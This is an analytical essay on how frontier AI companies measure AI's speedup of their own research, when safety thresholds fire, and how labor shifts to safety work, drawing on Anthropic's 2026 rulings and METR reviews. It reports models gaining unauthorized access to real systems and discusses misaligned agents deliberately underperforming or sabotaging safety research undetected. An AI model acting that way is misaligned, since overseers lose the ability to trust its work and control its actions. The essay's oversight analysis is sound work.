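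Anthropic's 2025 policy used a test in a similar way. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the company considered it safe to assume the model was below both of its thresholds for automated research. Such tests become useless once every new model passes them. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out even the lower threshold, automating an entry-level researcher's work, and that the judgment was becoming more subjective than it would like. According to a thread that wunan quoted, all of the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation.

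Harder tests are slow to build, and their results are imprecise near the limit of what they can measure. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the task length at which an early version of Mythos Preview succeeds half the time to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A company that had set a trigger at 30 hours could not have determined from this result whether the model was above or below it.

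A high score may also not lead to faster research. The models in METR's early-2025 trial did well on coding benchmarks of the time but still slowed experienced developers down. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tried to set a fixed safety margin for its tests. They were supposed to give warning while a model still had a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach a dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

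These objections give more reason to doubt that a pass proves danger than to doubt that a failure is reassuring. A model that can't run an experiment without help is unlikely to triple the pace of research, whatever the reason for its failure. But a test of whether a model can replace researchers could miss a large speedup from a model that only assists them. METR raised this objection in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. So the tasks have to cover the kinds of help that would speed researchers up most, and the company has to give the model its best tools.

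Marram could combine the measures by keeping ten unpublished research tasks and giving them to every new model before staff use it. If the model fails, Marram keeps measuring speedup every two months. If it passes, Marram lets only a small group use the model at first, measures their speedup within two weeks and acts on a single high reading. This might cut the total delay from six months to three. By the formula, Marram could then raise its trigger from 3.3 to 4.7 and still respond in time, or leave it at 3.3 and gain three months for safety work.

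OpenAI's Critical level also combines ability and speedup, since either a superhuman research agent or a fivefold acceleration is enough to reach it. But both conditions are extreme, so neither gives much warning of the other. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording lets a company use a model's ability test results to forecast the speedup. Forecasts let the company act sooner, but they are harder for outsiders to check than measurements.

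### Growth in experiment compute

Kwa objects that a threshold that counts only AI's contribution can stay silent while research speeds up enormously. He treats Anthropic's doubling as a research speedup of 2, or a labor speedup of about 3.5, which he thinks basically requires AI to do more than 90% of coding. If experiment compute grew eightfold in the meantime, then

3.5^0.55 × 8^0.45 ≈ 2.0 × 2.55 ≈ 5.1,

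so AI research would be about five times as fast before the threshold fired. If the doubling refers to overall capabilities, as Anthropic's text has it, the labor speedup has to reach 5.3 and the product is 6.4.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Compute already triples every year, which is ninefold over two years, so an eightfold rise in that time is no faster than usual. Similar growth also raised research effort before AI helped much, yet Anthropic's capability scores rose in nearly a straight line, likely because each further improvement took more effort and used up the extra compute. If that continues, the factor of 2.55 from compute mostly keeps research at its old pace, and most of the noticeable speedup comes from AI's doubling. Research effort would then rise fivefold, while the pace of research would rise closer to twofold.

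The objection is much stronger if compute starts to grow faster than it used to. Suppose a company's experiment compute grows 27-fold in two years instead of ninefold, while AI gives it a labor speedup of 2.2. The extra compute makes research 1.64 times as fast and AI makes it 1.54 times as fast, or 2.5 times together. A trigger set at a twofold research speedup from AI alone would not fire, even though new capabilities would be arriving well over twice as fast as the safety staff were used to.

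One remedy is to also track the total pace of progress and respond to it whatever the cause. Davidson recommends that a company pause, at least temporarily, whenever it makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, while it works out whether AI was responsible and whether the pace will last. He adds that many of the same protections may be necessary even if AI was not the cause.

A company can also keep a threshold based on AI's contribution and account for compute through the doubling time. Faster research brings better models sooner, and better models raise the labor speedup. If more compute makes research 1.64 times as fast, a doubling time of six months could shrink to about 3.7 months. With a danger level of 10, a six-month delay and a margin of 1.5, the trigger level then falls from 3.3 to 2.1. Marram would therefore need to recalculate its threshold whenever it signed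 a contract for a large new data center, even if its agents were no more useful than a month earlier.

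## Judging whether the threshold was crossed at Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic came close enough to its own threshold to test how well a company can judge whether it has crossed one. The threshold is a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress, with AI as a substantial cause. The company concluded in April that it had not met the threshold, then declared in November that it had.

| Date | Where Anthropic published it | What it concluded |
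|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Policy updates page | Claude Opus 4.6 has not crossed an earlier threshold, doing an entry-level researcher's work |
| April 7 | System card for Mythos Preview | The model has not crossed the doubling threshold |
| August 14 | Risk report on the models it had by July 15 | Progress is faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| September 1 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model speeds up research in line with current trends |
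| November 2 | Amended filing for its share offering | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the filing | The company has met the threshold, judging by what it expects from future models |

### The rulings of February and April

In February, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the earlier threshold was becoming difficult and subjective. Crossing that threshold would have required it to explain what harm a model with aims of its own might do and how it had guarded against this. Anthropic had already promised to publish such a report on every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it judged that the model had crossed the threshold. A mistaken judgment about Opus 4.6 would therefore have done little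 harm.

The company's February risk report was less convincing. In its May review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had not seen later evidence. METR also asked Anthropic to publish more leading indicators, measures that change before faster progress shows up in finished models. By the time the review came out, Anthropic's staff had been using a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, for more than two months.

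Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview had not crossed the doubling threshold, and estimated that the company was well short of a doubling. But it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Many automatically scored tests had become too easy to measure Mythos Preview's abilities. The remaining evidence was the trend in capability scores, which Anthropic called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and staff impressions, which it considered subjective and not necessarily reliable.

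Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they can generally elect and remove a majority of its board. They are therefore well placed to insist on a review. Mowshowitz notes that the trustees did not request one for the August report, and METR reviewed the report's section on automated research under a separate agreement with the company.

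### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a public version and a fuller private one. In the public version, the company reported a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

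METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was therefore true, but it would also have been true of an acceleration of 1.3. If Anthropic's estimate was as uncertain as METR's autumn estimate, which had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, a central estimate of 1.97 would mean a 47% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but readers of the public version had no reason to think the acceleration was close to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

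The risk of helping competitors can't explain this wording, because "roughly two" doesn't reveal any training method. Anthropic also let METR publish the figure of 1.97 in November, although it had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review. The uncertainty of the evidence was a better reason. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. But uncertainty is a reason to publish a range, and readers could learn only whether the estimate was above or below 2 from the public wording.

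METR concluded in its November review that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. Both can be true because Anthropic intends the threshold as an early warning. The danger, according to the report as Mowshowitz quotes it, is a feedback loop that scales up AI between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year, far beyond a doubling of the pace.

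The policy's threshold can also be met by a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic had clearer evidence that it had not met the threshold this way. It tests for this partly with CoBench, in which models look for the root causes of problems that its staff have already solved. Model 2, an unreleased model, succeeded on 63% of these problems, up from 55% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace all of its researchers would score about 85%.

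Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report was already a month out of date when it appeared, so the public's latest full account could be seven months old by the time the next one came out. System cards fill some of the gap but can be hard to interpret. In September, Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos 5.1 to be low partly because the model's effect on research was "in line with current trends". That would reassure someone who had read only the public August report more than someone who knew the trend was already close to a doubling.

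### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Three days after Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, METR published an estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The next day Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. She reasoned that the pace had doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so high. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

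Whether Cotra was right depends partly on the baseline. Her summary of the policy compares the current pace only with an earlier one, while the policy also compares it with the pace Anthropic would expect now without AI. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). Lifland and colleagues also get 1.7 from METR's estimates. For AI to double the pace relative to what it would be without AI, while still accounting for 80% of the increase, the total pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one.

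Anthropic may not have intended such a strict test, since under its policy automation need only plausibly account for a "substantial part" of the doubling. AI could also be more than doubling the pace of progress. If ideas had become harder to find, so that progress without AI would now be at 0.9 times the old pace, AI would be making it 2.2 times as fast.

The baseline is also disputed. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, though it thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. If people had raised the pace to 1.4 times its old level and held it there for three generations of models, Anthropic's policy would treat that higher pace as the baseline. Doubling the old pace would then count as only about a 1.4-fold acceleration. But METR's own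 baseline may include a period before late 2025 when Anthropic's progress was unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

Anthropic's policy also lets it act on a doubling it expects, so it did not need to settle these questions about the past. Zinner reports that in its November 10 filing, the company based its determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This was reasonable, because such evidence always arrives late. As far as is known, it also meant that Anthropic acted before most of the relevant researchers agreed that the July models had crossed the threshold.

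The day before, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. METR (2026) had tested that model in September and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. The two rulings are compatible, since the model can fall short while the company as a whole speeds up. But they show a weakness in ruling on one model at a time, because the pace of the company's research progress can double without any one model being responsible.

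A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications of meeting the threshold, and that more reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

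The clearest statement about a safety threshold appeared in a document for investors. By mid-November, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. Under US law, investors can sue over misleading statements or omissions in such a filing. Anthropic's safety policy carries no comparable penalty for a statement that is accurate but uninformative. The contrast between the filing and the August wording is a point in favor of mandatory disclosure, though it doesn't prove that legal liability made the company more forthcoming.

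### What the redactions kept from readers

METR's access differed from one review to the next, and so did Anthropic's control over what METR could publish.

| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report | The report and additional private material | Veto the whole review |
| Tests of Mythos 5.2 | The model, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher | Review and edit it before METR approved the final version |
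| Review of the August risk report, and assessment of acceleration | The private report, internal records and staff interviews | Remove non-public information |

METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions of its acceleration assessment. Anthropic gave METR more than it had expected, though the company could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them, so METR relied on the company's benchmark scores for those models. It could discuss the scores with the researchers who had produced the data.

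METR could disclose its overall conclusions about risk, whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the removed material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some items were hard to describe even in general terms without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Readers could see much of the evidence about the pace of progress, such as the trend in Anthropic's capability index. They could see far less of the evidence on the policy's other conditions, that AI is a substantial cause and that the trend is likely to lead to greater acceleration. Cotra notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for believing AI is now the main cause. Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, and METR could not share the company's forecasts for future models. Outsiders can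 therefore question METR's speedup estimate in detail, but they have to take its judgment of the cause and the outlook mostly on trust.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions after the assessment came out. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is stronger than ordinary trade secrecy, because if Anthropic published the methods that doubled its pace, its competitors might double theirs, and the danger the threshold is meant to warn of would arrive sooner.

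But a company with something to hide would give the same reason. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were still very uncertain.

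### Reporting a reading near the threshold

A company can report a close call honestly without revealing how it does its research. Suppose one of Marram's estimates of its research speedup is 1.9, just below its threshold of 2. It could publish:

1. The definition it used, and the date on which it last changed the wording.
2. The baseline, which for Marram is the pace it would expect from the same staff and computing power without AI.
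3. The central estimate of 1.9 and a 95% range, here 1.4 to 2.6.
4. Who checked the estimate, what they could see and what kinds of evidence Marram removed from their report.
5. The rule for unclear readings, which Marram wrote down before it had the estimate.

With that range, the true speedup has a 37% chance of being above 2. If Marram considers a late alarm three times as harmful as a false one, it should act once the chance exceeds 25%, so it would act on this result. Nobody would need to argue about whether 1.9 was close enough to 2, and Marram would gain nothing by describing the result as "less than 2".

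In August, Anthropic had a detailed definition, although its wording had taken effect only a week before the report's July 15 cutoff, and it gave METR access to the private version. But it did not publish a central estimate with a range, and it seems to have had no rule for an estimate just short of the threshold. Under Marram's rule, with an error as large as METR's, any estimate of the progress speedup above 1.7 would have been enough. The private figures would have met that condition with data from July, almost four months before the November 10 ruling.

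Anthropic could reasonably reply that the threshold was only an early warning and that it considered a false alarm more harmful than Marram does. It would then be justified in waiting for a higher estimate. But outsiders could judge whether it was applying that standard consistently only if it had published the standard beforehand. Another option is to do some of the required work regardless of the ruling, as in February. This suits small responses, such as writing a report, better than large ones, such as moving a third of the research staff.

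Unless a law requires this kind of reporting, a company can stop when the results become inconvenient. OpenAI has called for mandatory public tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research. Chan and colleagues at GovAI propose that companies report to governments confidentially. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full assessment and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

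Public tracking would let researchers, investors and competitors notice when a company's figures did not fit its other statements. But competitors would also learn from detailed figures, and they might spend more on automating their own research after seeing even a single high number. Confidential reporting to a government would avoid most of that, and the government could require every company to use the same definitions, so that a figure of 2 at OpenAI meant the same as a figure of 2 at Anthropic. However, the public would not know whether officials had understood the evidence or acted on it.

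The two proposals work better together. Companies could publish their definitions, baselines, estimates and ranges, and share the forecasts and technical details that would help a competitor only with governments. Officials would need enough expertise to question those details, but not a large staff. If each assessment took as much work as METR's, a government would need about three full-time assessors per company to produce a new one every two months.

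## Turning a reading into a shift of labor toward safety

Once its trigger fires, Marram has 30 days to raise its safety share from 20% to 50%. People, agents and computing power take different amounts of time to reassign, and they aren't all equally useful for safety research.

### What a company can move

Running an agent takes computing power, called inference compute. The times in this table are rough guesses for a company of Marram's size.

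| Resource | Time to move | What limits its use in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Hours | Many safety problems have no clear score, and people have to check the results |
| Inference compute | Hours, unless customers are using it | It sits idle if staff have not specified enough tasks for agents |
| Experiment compute | Days, as running jobs finish | Some safety research needs little of it |
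| Researchers | Weeks to change teams, months to learn a new field | Making a model more capable and finding out whether it is deceptive take different skills |

Anthropic reassigned many people in the summer of 2026, after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three of these incidents to a misconfigured test environment at another organization. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), around 150 product engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams, and researchers who work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) took on security and safeguards work. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria". An experienced engineer can be useful in security fairly soon, but may need much longer to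 contribute to the theory of how a model forms its aims. Marram should therefore send most of its 30 researchers to security, monitoring and testing at first.

Marram also has to move people to safety work. After the shift, its agents do 150 workdays of safety work each day. If a person needs two hours to check one agent-workday properly, the checking takes 300 hours a day. Fifty safety staff have 400 hours a day, which leaves 100 for deciding what to work on next. If Marram had moved only the agents, its original 20 safety staff would have had 160 hours a day, enough to check at most 80 of the 150 agent-workdays.

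Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but then the company has to trust those systems. Cotra says in her interview with 80,000 Hours that people slow the work down if they check everything, but may give AI systems the power to take over if they stop checking. She thinks a crucial step is working out how far safeguards and tests can justify relying on the systems' output.

### Proposals to redirect AI labor

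Cotra calls the period when AI has begun to automate AI research "crunch time." According to Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview, the plan for this period is to redirect substantial AI labor from further acceleration to protective work. Before crunch time, people should concentrate on projects that inherently take a long time, which the warning-time formula also implies.

Another account of the interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, points out that the companies say they will redirect resources to alignment and security, but none had committed to redirecting a particular fraction of its AI labor when Cotra recorded the interview in October 2025. It also warns that competitive pressure during crunch time could be irresistible. A company is more likely to keep to a fraction it chose before it knew how much it would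 have to give up.

The forecast *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests two forms such a commitment could take. A company could promise a fixed percentage of its compute to automated safety research, or it could use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Davidson's suggestion to give alignment agents more than twice as much compute as capabilities agents is a version of the first, and amounts to at least two thirds of the two groups' combined compute.

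Early access is easier to check than a percentage, because an auditor only has to look at who used the new model and when. But it shifts less labor than it seems to, because capabilities teams still have the previous model. If a new frontier model arrived every ten weeks, a month of early access would give safety teams sole use of the best model about 40% of the time. The forecast also recommends writing detailed research proposals in advance, so that agents have something to work on. This would help Marram a great deal, because it has only 30 days to find useful work for another 90 agent-workdays a day.

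### When AI speeds up safety less than capabilities

If AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, safety's share of effective labor falls even when its share of staff stays fixed. Suppose a company has 10% of its labor in safety, and AI gives its capabilities staff a labor speedup of 3 and its safety staff a speedup of 1.5. Weighting each group by its speedup gives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for capabilities and 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for safety. Safety's effective share is then 0.15/2.85, or about 5.3%.

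To bring the effective share back to 10%, the company has to put about 18% of its labor into safety. To reach 20%, it needs about 33%. If *r* is the capabilities speedup divided by the safety speedup, and *e* is the effective share the company wants, then

share of labor needed = *re* / (1 − *e* + *re*).

| Capabilities speedup ÷ safety speedup | Effective share with 10% of labor | Labor needed for an effective 10% | Labor needed for an effective 20% |
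|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 6.9% | 14% | 27% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 18% | 33% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 25% | 43% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 36% | 56% |

If the ratio at Marram is 2, its 20% safety share before the trigger is effectively 11%, and its 50% share afterward is effectively 33%.

A company could not see any of this from a single company-wide speedup. In the example, the average labor speedup is 2.85. If AI helped safety staff as much as capabilities staff, the average would be 3.0, and hardly any survey or trial could distinguish 2.85 from 3.0. Yet to reach an effective share of 20%, safety would need 33% of labor in the example and 20% if the speedups were equal. A company therefore has to measure the safety and capabilities speedups separately, even if only the capabilities speedup sets off the trigger.

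The effective share measures labor, which does not translate directly into progress. Capabilities researchers spend much of their time waiting for compute, so by Greenblatt's formula a labor speedup of 3 makes their research only 1.8 times as fast. If safety research depends less on compute, with a labor exponent of, say, 0.8 instead of 0.55, a labor speedup of 1.5 would make it 1.4 times as fast. Safety staff would then get about three quarters as much done for each step of capabilities progress as they did before AI. That is a loss of about a quarter, while the effective share falls by nearly half, from 10% to 5.3%.

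But adding people helps less than the formula implies. If a team needs four times the staff to double its pace, making up for a twofold difference in speedup takes about 31% of the company's labor, rather than the 18% the formula gives. Both adjustments depend on numbers that nobody has measured for safety research, so a company should treat the formula as a first estimate.

### Evidence on how much AI speeds up safety work

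*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. The forecaster rated five areas of each on seven factors, such as how long the tasks are, how easily success can be recognized and how much progress depends on compute. Each rating combined the forecaster's judgment with the judgments of three AI models. Capabilities averaged 6.45 and safety 5.21, on a scale where 10 means most open to a speedup from AI.

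| Capabilities area | Score | Safety area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (the tools and code around a model) | 7.35 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 |
| Training efficiency | 7.09 | AI control (safeguards against a model that works against its developers) | 5.78 |
| Training data | 6.22 | Interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) | 5.53 |
| Post-training | 6.21 | Scalable oversight (supervising models on work people can't easily judge) | 4.76 |
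| Pretraining algorithms | 5.37 | Alignment theory | 4.04 |

Four of the five capabilities areas score above every safety area. Pretraining algorithms are the exception because testing them takes so much compute. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and warns that the result depends on uncertain weights. Feedback quality affects the result most. Without that factor, the two averages are about 6.0 and 5.9, because safety's lower compute needs then offset its other disadvantages. A company that learned to score safety work reliably could therefore close much of the gap.

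One commenter thought the ratings for task length were wrong for the more advanced models that would do automated research. To improve a model that can already do week-long tasks, researchers have to test it on tasks at least that long, so each experiment takes longer. Many areas of alignment research could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. Capabilities researchers can avoid the longer experiments by finding a quick test that predicts success on long tasks, but the objection is a good reason not to assume that the order is fixed. The scores also can't be converted into a ratio of speedups for the formula, because they measure how open an area is to automation.

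The best-known experiment, which seems to favor safety, is good evidence that agents can add a lot of parallel labor to a safety problem that has a score, but weak evidence about how much faster they make a safety researcher. In Anthropic's April 2026 test, agents closed 97% of a performance gap on an alignment problem, while two human researchers closed 23%. According to Anthropic, the agents proposed hypotheses, shared findings with one another and designed every experiment. But they took 800 hours in total, while two people working for a week have about 80. The agents therefore closed less of the gap per hour, although this comparison is a little unfair to them because the early gains on a problem are usually the easiest. They closed more of it overall because a company can run many agents at once, in this case at about $22 an hour.

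The agents' result also failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Some capabilities gains on small models disappear at full size too, but researchers find out when the large model scores lower than expected. If a safety method stops working at full size, the model may still pass its tests and misbehave only in situations nobody checks.

Anthropic guarded against some of these problems in an August 2026 study, in which Claude worked on one alignment failure at a time. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and data, trained a student model and tested it. Each method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, usually over three to five benchmarks. Methods that made the student less capable did not count, and the rules barred Claude from training its own good behavior into the student. A monitoring agent read every method before it ran. The study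 also tried the methods on alignment tests that Claude had never seen. A company needs this kind of check before it counts agents' safety work as progress.

All of this assumes that agents try equally hard on both kinds of work. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* treats deliberate underperformance or sabotage by misaligned AI systems as a much bigger obstacle to safety research than to capabilities research. The forecaster gave this risk a low weight because it may never materialize, and found that leaving it out would not change the overall conclusion.

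Hidden underperformance would damage a speedup trigger more than open refusal would, because staff would not know that the work had not been done. If agents did only 60% as much on safety work as on capabilities work, a 10% share of agent labor would be equivalent to about a 6% share at full output, and records of running time or spending would not reveal the shortfall.

This evidence weakly suggests that AI currently speeds up safety research less than capabilities research, by an unknown factor that varies a lot between areas. The difference is probably small for building monitoring tools or running tests and large for alignment theory. Marram could estimate the difference by adapting METR's fixed research task. The same people would do one capabilities task and one safety task with the current model, and similar tasks with an older one. Agents would also do some identical tasks labeled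 once as capabilities work and once as safety work, to catch any difference in effort.

Even good estimates of the speedups would leave the required labor uncertain. If Marram knew each speedup to within a factor of 1.3, and the errors were independent, it would know their ratio to within a factor of about 1.45. If the measured ratio were 2, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.9, and safety could need anywhere from 26% to 42% of labor to reach an effective share of 20%. Marram's move to 50% would be enough across that range, but a smaller company that could spare only 30% of its labor would not know whether that was enough.

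### How a shift can leak

When a company moves a resource away from capabilities research, something else may take its place. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, increased compute use by its other models offset about 85% of the drop in Astra's use. Research may have lost more than the remaining 15% suggests if the other models were less capable, but the restriction freed up little compute.

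At Marram, a leak of that size would undo most of the slowdown in capabilities research. The company moves 90 of its 240 capabilities agent-workdays to safety. If the remaining capabilities staff replace 85% of those workdays by running more copies of other models, they end up with about 226, a cut of 6% instead of 38%. Safety would still have its 150 agent-workdays, so a report that covered only safety teams would show complete success. Safety's share of all agent labor would be 40%, not the promised 50%, and the 50 people left in capabilities research would each have more agents than before.

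Waiting periods lose some of their effect in a similar way. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait before each new model does AI research would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

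Safety work can itself advance capabilities. For example, a better way to judge a model's answers can make the model more honest, but can also serve as a reward signal for training it to be more capable. This is no reason to avoid such work, but an auditor who counted all of it as safety would overstate how much labor had shifted.

Limiting the total compute for capabilities research, whichever model uses it, would stop one model from replacing another. Lifland sees more promise in compute caps on AI research than Amodei does. Capabilities research could still speed up under a cap as models do more with the same compute, so Marram would have to lower the cap from time to time. Marram would also need the auditor to check what capabilities teams still use, since the leak doesn't appear in the safety teams' records.

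### What Anthropic did in November 2026

The largest recent shift toward safety came on November 30, 20 days after Anthropic declared it had met its doubling threshold. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and announces voluntary steps by the company. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In recent months it had already moved dozens from the same teams indefinitely. Unlike the product engineers moved in the summer, these staff worked on making models more capable, so the move takes labor directly from capabilities research.

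Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted the 14-day wait. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. He said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time and would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

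The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these steps would gain. Gould and Bostock used its forecasting model, so the figures in the table are not independent.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
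| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The training delay postpones dangerous capabilities so little because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and the run can use whatever the researchers find in the meantime. Amodei acknowledges this in a footnote but says the research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If Lifland's estimate is right, it makes up about 94%. Lifland thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the delay, but a small correction would not reconcile his estimate with Amodei's claim. The two may be referring to different delays, since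 the next model could come out weeks late while dangerous capabilities, which also depend on later models, arrive almost on time.

Critics have treated the numbers as proof that the steps are inadequate. Olle Häggström, who argued after Amodei's first essay for stopping altogether, calls the 14-day promise "lame" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The delay is certainly short, but the estimates leave out the work that the reassigned staff will do. 100 people put in about 3,000 workdays in six weeks, or about 25,000 in a year if they stay in safety. The change of teams could easily matter more for Anthropic's readiness than two or three extra days.

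Nobody outside the company can tell what fraction of its research this shift represents. Moving 100 people would raise the safety share of human labor by ten percentage points if Anthropic had 1,000 researchers, and by about three if it had 3,000. The announcement also doesn't specify how many agents or how much experiment compute will move with them. If each person who stays in capabilities research gets more agents, the safety share of human and AI labor combined could fall.

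The steps also differ from a speedup trigger in other ways. Amodei attributed the training delay to a higher standard of safety, not to a measured speedup, even though Anthropic had such a measurement. The company had not announced in advance how many people it would move or when, and whether the delay ends in January depends on whether the company is satisfied with its progress. A trigger would have set all of this before Anthropic measured the speedup.

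Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell what Anthropic would have done anyway. A reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training regardless. Another reader replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Another comment pointed out that the company was also making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers to safety. The staff move is persuasive evidence of a sacrifice, since a company gains little commercially by taking more than 100 people off its most important teams, but it doesn't show whether the delay set Anthropic back.

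No frontier company is known to have published a rule that ties the share of labor spent on safety to a measured speedup. Anthropic comes closest, because it has a numerical speedup threshold and has declared it met, but its policy doesn't require it to shift labor in response. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't require a shift of labor either.

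A company that adopted such a rule alone would be promising to slow its capabilities research just when AI was helping it most, while its rivals made no such promise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) after the summer's slowdowns that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". If every frontier company had to raise its safety share at the same measured speedup, complying would weaken each company's competitive position less, but each would also have reason to doubt the others' measurements.
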